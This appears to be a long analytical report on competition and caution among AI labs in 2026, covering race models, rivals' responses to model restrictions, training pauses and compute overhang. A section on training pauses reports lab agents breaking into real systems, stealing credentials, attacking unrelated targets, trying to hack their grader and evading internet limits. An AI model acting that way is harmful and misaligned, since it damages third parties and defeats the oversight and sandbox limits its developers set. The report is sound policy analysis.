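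Early accidents may make competitors more careful if the careless competitor suffers most. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety develop faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. A lab whose model damages other people's computers has less to lose, unless customers, courts or regulators penalize it.

A penalty is easy to add to the two-team race. Suppose a team that causes a disaster loses a further f. Winning instead of the rival is now worth s(e + f) − f, and each unit of safety the team gives up costs it 1 + f when it wins. Setting the benefit of a small cut equal to its cost, as before, gives:

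**s = (f + m(1 + f)/2)/(e + f), or 1 if that is larger than 1**

With m = 0.5 and e = 1, a penalty of half the prize raises safety from 0.25 to 0.58, and a penalty equal to the prize raises it to 0.75.

Askell and colleagues think that such penalties explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They give several reasons why the penalties may be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. The penalty is also limited to what the company can pay, however large the disaster.

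Customers can also penalise caution, as they did when they objected to Anthropic keeping their data for 30 days to detect misuse. But the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks over a reported bypass, even though no disaster had occurred. If labs expect more such orders, f is well above zero, although a poorly explained order gives them little idea of which precautions would have avoided it.

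### When labs can cooperate

Askell and colleagues treat caution as a collective action problem, in which every lab would be better off if all were careful but each is tempted to cut corners. Suppose two labs each earn 8 if both are careful and 4 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 10. Each lab therefore earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does.

If a careless lab faces a penalty of 3, it earns 7 when the other lab is careful and 1 when it isn't. A lab that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 8p from being careful and 7p + (1 − p) from being careless, so it will be careful if p is more than one half. With a penalty of 5, it would be careful whatever it expected its rival to do. So a modest penalty can be enough if the labs trust each other to be careful, and a larger one works even if they don't.

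Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and compute affects at least two of them. One is that a lab loses little if it is careful and its rival isn't, which is more likely when compute is scarce. Another is that a lab gains little by taking advantage of a careful rival, which is less likely if the lab has spare compute to serve the rival's customers. The other three are trust, large shared benefits from cooperation, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

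Cooperation is harder between close competitors, because a small betrayal can put either one ahead. It is easier when labs deal with each other repeatedly, since a lab that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to respond in the next round. Labs that release several models a year get many such rounds. If progress became so fast that a single model could decide the race, there would be no next round, and a lab would have much less reason to keep an agreement.

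## What rivals did after each restriction

The race models don't settle how labs respond when one of them holds a model back. Between April and early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each delayed or limited at least one strong model, and their rivals knew about it. A rival can match the restriction, sell to customers who can't get the model, speed up its own work, or copy the withheld model.

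### How each response affects safety

A restriction helps mainly by giving defenders time, which runs out when anyone widely releases a comparable model. The least cautious lab with such a model therefore decides how long the protection lasts. If three labs finish equally capable models on the same day and plan to hold them back for 30, 20 and 2 weeks, defenders get 2 weeks.

When a rival matches a lab's restriction, it preserves the time gained by that restriction. The first lab also loses less business by being cautious, because its customers have nothing better to switch to.

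A rival that sells to customers shut out by a restriction does little harm if its model is weaker or its safeguards work, but it does more harm if it competes by being less strict. Amodei says this already happens in biology, where Claude's safeguards block many harmless questions and competitors sometimes "sell against us" by advertising fewer limits. He said this in a reply to a critic, and thezvi reprints the reply.

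If a rival speeds up after a restriction, this mostly affects its later models, since no lab can train a frontier model in a few weeks. But the rival can shorten the testing of a model it has nearly finished, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

A restriction can slow copying because rivals need access to a model's answers to train on them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them through means such as training on American models' answers, adopting methods American labs have already proved, and stealing secrets. If American labs held back every new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs might lose about six months of material to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change.

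That argument is weaker when only one lab restricts its model. From late April, OpenAI was selling a model of roughly Mythos Preview's class, so anyone who wanted to learn from such a model could study that one.

### The record from April to December

The restrictions in the table include delays, limits on who gets a model and limits on what it will do.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | A rival release that followed, and its terms | Earliest evidence of comparable capability |
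|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to selected partners only | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 23 April, general release | 30 April: GPT-5.5 completes AISI's network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Anthropic sells Fable 5 with safeguards and keeps Mythos 5 for partners | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June, open for anyone to download | None by July, when AISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic models from November 2025 and February 2026 |
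| 3 September | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and limits its help with hacking | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September, vetted defenders first | 30 September: Google's own claim that Argon can find, confirm and fix serious flaws |
| By mid-September | Meta delays a Muse model | Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 22 September, on sale | Unknown while Meta's model was unreleased |
| 30 September | Google opens Argon to vetted defenders only | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Companies' own claims only |
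| By 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November, though the pause may have begun later | Unknown, since the paused models are unreleased |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later, Google announced Argon in the post *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). According to Business Today, paying developers and Google's Ultra subscribers would get access next, but Google gave no date.

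According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the last, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Rollouts can be staged, so the number of launches doesn't show how many people could use each model. Coding skill is also only a rough guide to hacking skill.

### The protective window for Mythos Preview

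OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. A week later AISI published its tests, and Willison (2026) pointed out that the two models were comparable at finding security flaws but only GPT-5.5 was generally available. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on a simulated company network and beat it on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

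In May, AISI reported further results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 now completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models with confidence. If both were equally good, nine successes would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is a better reason to think Anthropic had moved ahead again, because its model had kept improving while most customers couldn't buy it.

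The protective window, the time between the restriction and wider use of a comparable model, was therefore 16 days. If we ignore GPT-5.5 and count until Anthropic released Fable 5, it was nine weeks. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws. At their May pace of about 50 fixes a month, open-source maintainers would have fixed about 27 of these in 16 days and 105 in nine weeks.

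Large companies could repair their own software faster, so they probably benefited more from the window. The window may also have lasted longer than 16 days in practice. AISI measured what GPT-5.5 could do, but ordinary customers could do less with it if OpenAI's safeguards blocked most hacking attempts. A determined attacker could still have tried to bypass those safeguards, whereas an attacker without access to Mythos Preview had to gain access first.

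Like Anthropic, OpenAI planned to restrict a release. Its officials had said that a separate cybersecurity product would go only to a small group of partners, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Meanwhile, OpenAI sold everyone a general model that did nearly as well on the network attack as Anthropic's restricted model.

### How far behind the open models are

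An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, ends the window more completely, because its developer can't withdraw it and users can remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

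AISI measured the lag by finding an older closed model with similar scores and comparing release dates. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The open models did worse on the long network attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't the best of its time, so it lagged the best models by more than seven months on this test. AISI had fewer of these simulations than short tasks and gave them less weight.

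If a lag of 4 to 7 months also held for Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against that inference because it couldn't tell from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In June, GLM-5.2 clearly did not yet match Mythos Preview. Together, the two estimates suggest that defenders had about two weeks before a comparable model went on sale and several months before an open one, which could not be withdrawn, became available.

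A weaker open model can still appeal to attackers if it rarely refuses requests or costs little to run. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but usually gave in when the testers asked again. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

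GLM-5.2 also shows how an unserved market attracts rivals. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that the model had won praise in Silicon Valley for matching the agentic abilities of Opus 4.8. At the time, the US government was still debating how to let Anthropic release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after ordering the company to cut off foreign users. Customers who had lost Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead, though it was weaker, at least for security work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release but still behind the American frontier.

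### What the hold cost Anthropic

In October the critic Nathan Calvin questioned whether Anthropic's conduct matched its message on safety. His examples included its compute deals, worth about $500 billion, and the large amount of compute it used to speed up its own research. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay of Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's defence on 21 October.

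Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He said releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that in return many companies had secured their systems before such models became common.

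The dates partly support the claim about the lead. If Anthropic had launched in February, it would have been alone on the market for 8 to 12 weeks before GPT-5.5 arrived. Instead, it waited until 9 June and reached ordinary customers almost seven weeks after OpenAI. Anthropic therefore gave up its whole lead in hacking skill in the general market, although Mythos Preview may have been further ahead at other work.

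But Anthropic could not have sold the model on the day it first worked. A lab has to test a new model, write its documentation and find the machines to run it. If this work would have taken Anthropic until 7 April anyway, a general launch on that date would have come only 16 days before GPT-5.5. How much Anthropic lost by restricting the model depends heavily on when it would otherwise have launched, a date it never had to choose.

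Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while it held the model back. Its reported figures imply sales of about $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.5 billion in the second. Fable 5 was on general sale for only about three days of the second quarter, between its launch and the government's order. In the third quarter, customers could buy Fable 5 throughout, and revenue growth slowed to 47%.

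These figures show that Anthropic kept growing despite the restriction, but not how much more it would have earned with Mythos Preview on sale. If a general release had raised revenue by 20% from 7 April to 9 June, Anthropic would have taken in about $1.6 billion more. That assumes it had spare machines or could earn more per machine with the new model, but it was short of compute that spring. The loss of customers to rivals might have reduced revenue only later, so the slower third quarter fits Amodei's account but also several other explanations.

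Critics doubt Anthropic's sacrifice for different reasons. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal through the decisions on Amodei's list, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, in ways the public can't always see. The software developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches, and who uses Claude, sees a pattern of warnings that coincide with product launches and fundraising, but admits he can't prove anyone planned the timing. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down may be sincere, but that a slower pace would also benefit the leading labs strategically.

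Amodei is probably right that Anthropic gave up some of its lead, and his claim that defenders benefited is reasonable for the companies that had access. He also said a full release would have made much more economic sense, which is harder to accept without figures, given the shortage of machines. Not every company got to prepare before what he called "the deluge", because GPT-5.5 was on sale within weeks.

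### The November hold

On 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. He set no end date, saying the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

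Headlines overstated how broad and definite the hold was. The six weeks in Amodei's announcement apply to the start of training for the next model, but Johnson describes them as a delay to the release of the latest one. The release pause is a separate decision that covers only the general release of new frontier models, so selected partners could still get a new model, and Anthropic went on selling everything it had already launched.

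Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company had kept updating both lines in recent months. Customers therefore already had a new model, and the pause delayed only some later launches, which may include some of the unreleased models that METR studied in the autumn.

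The pause does fairly little harm to Anthropic's business at first because the company can rely on a three-week-old product for a while, but the harm grows with time because most of its revenue comes from recent models. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the classifiers took three months to fix, Anthropic could lose its whole lead on the models it was holding back.

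Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought the delays would cost. The shares were also being added to a set of global stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

By early December it was too soon to see how rivals would respond. OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The company did not announce a matching pause on releases.

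### Imitation and racing

Rivals most clearly imitated Anthropic in how they released their strongest models. By the end of September, OpenAI and Google had also given a powerful model to selected defenders first. Google also planned to let trusted defenders work without its standard cyber restrictions, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon, Deep-Reasoning AI Model For Code And Cybersecurity* (2026).

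OpenAI also copied a promise from Anthropic. In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman replied that "we will do the same", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains it partly by competition for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, giving the other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Amodei concedes that the strategy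 works best for the leading lab, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

This imitation did not visibly slow the pace of launches. In September, the month of the essay, American labs launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants, while ten Chinese companies launched 16, according to NDTV. Those totals are a crude measure of competition because they mix major and minor models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, in early October.

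The delay before wider sale also shrank. Anthropic waited nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview before selling a model of that class to everyone, while OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying customers within days. Competition may have made labs less cautious. Or labs may have learned to block dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and no longer needed to withhold the whole model. The launch dates fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for safety.

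None of the cases in the table clearly shows a race to cut caution, in which a lab drops safeguards or shortens its tests because a rival has held back. The closest is GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could not have trained it in the 16 days after Mythos Preview appeared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already describing the new base model behind GPT-5.5, nicknamed Spud, when Big Technology wrote about the two companies the week after the Mythos launch. At most, Anthropic's decision affected when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and on what terms.

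OpenAI might have restricted Astra and sold GPT-5.5 freely even without Anthropic or any other competitor, because its own rules require stronger safeguards for models that reach the "Critical" level. Astra had reached that level and GPT-5.5 had not.

Other shared causes could produce the same pattern. Several labs' models reached dangerous levels of hacking skill within a few months of each other, so the labs may have adopted similar precautions because they faced similar problems. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for early access to new models, which gives a lab a reason to release in stages. OpenAI wanted time to add machines for Astra, so a common shortage of compute may explain part of what looks like copied caution.

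The record fits a mixture of imitation and racing, with labs copying each other's methods of restricting a model while still competing to sell the next one sooner. But six cases from four companies can't establish what caused any of these decisions, especially since the same few labs appear both as the one restricting a model and as the one responding. Dated internal plans would be better evidence. If a lab cut its scheduled testing from four weeks to two after a rival restricted a model, that would point to racing, while a lab that responded by adding a vetted-access stage would probably be imitating its rival.

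## Training pauses while data centres keep growing

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their training while their computing capacity grew. A training pause slows the lab itself because it leaves the lab without a new model to use or sell, whereas a lab that withholds a finished model can still use it to build another. During a pause, the lab still pays for its machines, and more keep arriving under contracts it signed a year or more earlier.

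### The pauses of August and September

The August pauses followed break-ins by the labs' own AI agents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

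For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment, as Nolan (2026) reported. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic reported a similar problem on 30 July, after a review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had broken into three organisations. An outside firm's test environment had mistakenly allowed internet access, and four models got into real systems during exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours, according to The Indian Express (2026). One gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

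Accounts differ on how much Anthropic paused in response. Nolan writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The Indian Express, relying on the prospectus, writes that it suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. If the narrower account is right, most of Anthropic's training could have continued.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The pause also covered testing and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, so it would have slowed researchers who relied on those models as assistants. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It is unclear whether training has resumed.

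On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already trained the model, so halting the rollout restricted a release but did not by itself slow any training.

| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
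|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Models' break-ins during tests | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Agents that probed government sites or evaded internet limits | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Until safeguards improve |
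| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | No date given |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |

### Anthropic's delay, told twice

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training a large model, when it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it acts on the values and intentions its developers want it to have. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

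Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If this research recovered a third of the six weeks, for example, the next model would arrive four weeks late.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. As Tech Trenches points out, the company said there that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". The statement appeared among the risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong for its shareholders. Anthropic warned in the same section that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as evidence that Anthropic believed in the safety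 laws he was proposing.

Both accounts can be true, since a delay can make a model safer and also weaken the company's competitive position. The risk factor makes the later claim somewhat more believable, because Anthropic admitted this disadvantage to prospective investors. However, Anthropic cited only theft in October, then both theft and alignment in November. It may have added alignment as a purpose after filing the prospectus, or it may already have had both purposes and mentioned only theft in the filing.

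Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, but believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. American investors can sue over an important false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

That protection is weaker here than it sounds. Investors usually sue because a company hid bad news and the share price fell when it came out. If Anthropic had exaggerated a delay, it would have hidden that its next model was closer than investors thought, and learning this would be unlikely to lose them money. A lawsuit would be a greater threat if Anthropic had blamed safety for a delay caused by a technical failure.

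The date of the filing is better evidence, because Anthropic disclosed the delay before November, when the run was due to start. It therefore did not invent the delay afterwards to excuse a missed start. It could still have had other reasons to prefer January. For example, it expected all of SpaceX's capacity by December and might have wanted to wait for those machines anyway.

An evaluator inside the company could settle much of this by reading the planning documents from before October and the logs of computing jobs since then. In September Amodei called bringing in such evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has begun working with them, but gives them less access than employees have. METR's review at Anthropic ended on 29 October, so it can't confirm that the run didn't start in November.

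### The compute overhang argument

People who oppose pauses argue that the supply of chips continues while a lab stops training. When the lab starts again, it can train a much larger model than its last one, so capability rises in one big jump instead of several smaller steps. Big jumps are more dangerous because researchers have fewer intermediate models in which to find new faults and defenders have less warning.

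The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If the compute available for the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, a pause of d days allows a run that is larger by a factor of:

**g^(d/365)**

If capacity grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^(42/365), or 1.20, during a six-week pause, so the lab could restart with a run about 20% larger. The table compares this with threefold growth, the rate Amodei estimated for the industry's total capacity.

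| Length of pause | Size of run at restart, threefold growth | Size of run at restart, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
| Six weeks | 1.13 times | 1.20 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Six months | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| One year | 3 times | 5 times |

If each doubling of compute adds about the same improvement, as Amodei thinks, 20% more compute adds only about a quarter as much as a doubling would. But the formula assumes that capacity grows smoothly, when in practice it arrives in large blocks. A lab that pauses for six weeks might restart with twice as many machines if a new data centre opens in that time, or with no more than it had before if nothing is delivered.

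The formula also leaves out better methods. If research continued during the pause, and each year of it tripled what a lab could get from each chip (an invented figure), the gain over six weeks would be 37% instead of 20%. A lab can limit this part of the overhang only by slowing its research as well as its large training runs.

The more serious problem for supporters of a pause is that the lab may soon catch up with where it would have been. Suppose a lab starts a run every six months, each run takes the same time, and compute grows fivefold a year. Without a pause, its next two runs use 100 and 224 units of compute. If both start six weeks late and use all the hardware available by then, they use 120 and 269. The first new model arrives six weeks late but is slightly better than the one the lab would have had. The lab falls behind again for six weeks when the second run would have finished,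 and then has a better model again. Apart from the initial six weeks, the pause mostly changes when each new model arrives.

The lab would stay six weeks behind its original path if it kept its runs to their planned sizes. A pause therefore delays the lab for longer if it comes with a limit on the size of the next run. Anthropic's reported terms cover when the run starts but not how large it can be.

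A pause by one lab also doesn't create much of an overhang for the world. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google train at the usual pace, the best available model still improves in the usual steps. Anthropic may fall behind, but the public doesn't face a sudden jump when it resumes. The overhang argument applies mainly when every lab pauses, and the fear of losing to rivals mainly when only one does, so someone who uses both against the same pause is probably giving at least one too much weight.

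### What six weeks buys

Some precautions work only if a lab takes them before training begins. A lab can't recall stolen weights, so it needs to secure the machines before the weights exist. It also can't easily remove what a model learned from bad pretraining data. Mathur says in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic is also improving its training data and checking, before it uses new methods, whether they would make a model harder to monitor. These precautions would still be in place if training restarted with 20% more compute.

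Whether they outweigh the larger run depends on how fast safety gets harder. In Jensen and colleagues' model, with the same exponents as before, a lab that makes a run 20% larger needs more safety compute to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster: 10% more if θ is 0.5, and 45% more if θ is 2. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in July. A 45% increase would bring that to a little under 9%, which looks manageable for a lab that is moving more than 100 people to safety and related work.

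When people first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. On this view, a pause then would have let chips accumulate while researchers learned little. He describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, because researchers can now learn from a model that deceives its testers or attacks other computers.

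But he hopes to gain far more than six weeks. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would need nearly nine six-week delays to gain one year, assuming it never made up any of the lost time.

Repeated short waits don't add up to a year either, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of labs waiting before using each new frontier model for research. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic is trying would delay it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's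 researchers can do the same while pretraining waits. The exact figures depend on a speculative model of how AI research speeds up, but both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei wants.

Six weeks is a larger part of a lab's lead. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei called it "very substantial in a race" because the leading American labs are close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it. At the pace METR estimated, six weeks now brings as much progress as eleven weeks used to.

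### What happens to the machines

Anthropic is short of compute, so it has other work for the machines it set aside for pretraining. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic uses about $4.5 billion of compute in six weeks. If the postponed run would have taken a fifth of that, the delay frees about $900 million of compute. This could replace short-term rentals that would cost nearly $1.4 billion at the 50% premium assumed earlier.

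Unlike a restriction on sales, a training delay can therefore leave a lab with more money at first. The lab loses money later because the new model arrives late. If that model would have raised revenue by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion at the third-quarter level of sales, and more if sales have grown by then. The early savings offset part of this loss, but they would be close to zero for a lab with spare machines.

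The new restricted clusters may make future training pauses more expensive. A lab that isolates machines to protect its most sensitive models can't simply use them to serve customers when training stops. Anthropic would then lose some of the flexibility it gets from running all its capacity as a single pool.

### Why a long pause is different

If hardware kept growing fivefold a year, the first training run after a one-year pause could be five times as large as the last one before it. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a six-week delay.

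Hardware would keep growing at that rate for only about 12 to 18 months, because that is how far ahead labs order capacity. After that, growth would depend on orders placed during the pause, and a lab that had stopped making new models would have trouble paying for them. With fivefold annual growth, orders already placed would create an overhang of 5 to 11 times, and a longer pause would add to it more slowly.

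If one lab pauses training alone for a year, the computing capacity it frees up may also go to a rival. Anthropic could cancel its SpaceX rentals to save money, but SpaceX could then train Grok on the same machines. Anthropic would also lose customers to newer models, leaving more of its remaining chips idle.

Money limits how long each lab can wait. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its public offering, while OpenAI was having difficulty closing a funding round. OpenAI had lowered its target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). A lab that struggles to raise money is less able to sustain a long pause, although showing investors that it can control its agents may help it raise more.

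Amodei calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that labs can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi notes that he doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his main objection is practical and better ways to verify a pause could change his mind; otherwise, his case depends much more on his belief that AI can be built safely.

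### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. If investors had thought the delay would do serious harm, we might have expected the price to fall.

But funds that track MSCI's global share index had to buy the stock that day, and several banks had begun covering the company with buy ratings, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026). The shares had also been rising before the essay, gaining about 11% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

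The delay was also not entirely new to investors, because the prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining by more than a month. The essay made the delay slightly longer and raised the possibility of an extension, so it should have moved the share price much less than the first disclosure would have if the shares had already been trading.

The share price might have risen more on 30 November without the six-week delay, so the rise does not establish Tech Trenches' conclusion that investors did not see the delay as a cost. The company was worth close to $2 trillion at its opening price of about $111.50 a share on its first day of trading, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. The rise on 30 November therefore added about $260 billion to its value. A delay that cost a billion or two dollars would be too small to detect in a movement of that size.

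The shares kept swinging, reaching $123.20 that Thursday, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. A few days earlier they had traded as low as $73.85.

Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected the delay to have no "material impacts" on revenue and said that investors had already allowed for short delays, given Anthropic's record. He warned that this could change if Anthropic extended them.

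## Promises and laws that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic can extend its training delay on its own, but every month it waits alone gives its rivals more time to pass it. The leading labs' safety policies allow for this by letting them relax some promises if a competitor does not hold back. A rule that applied to every lab would remove part of the problem, though each lab would still owe the same amount for compute.

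### What the safety policies allow

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a wider exception that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

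Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping the company's model training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

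Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds a lab might carry on as the danger rose gradually, because it would never reach a point where it had to stop. A promise to pause is most useful when competition gives a lab strong reasons not to, and that is when Anthropic can now set its promise aside. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. A rival could release Anthropic from its promise just by buying enough compute to close the gap, without doing anything careless.

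Yet by late October Anthropic had decided to delay a training run even though no rival had agreed to wait. Kaplan's argument evidently applies more to long pauses than to short ones.

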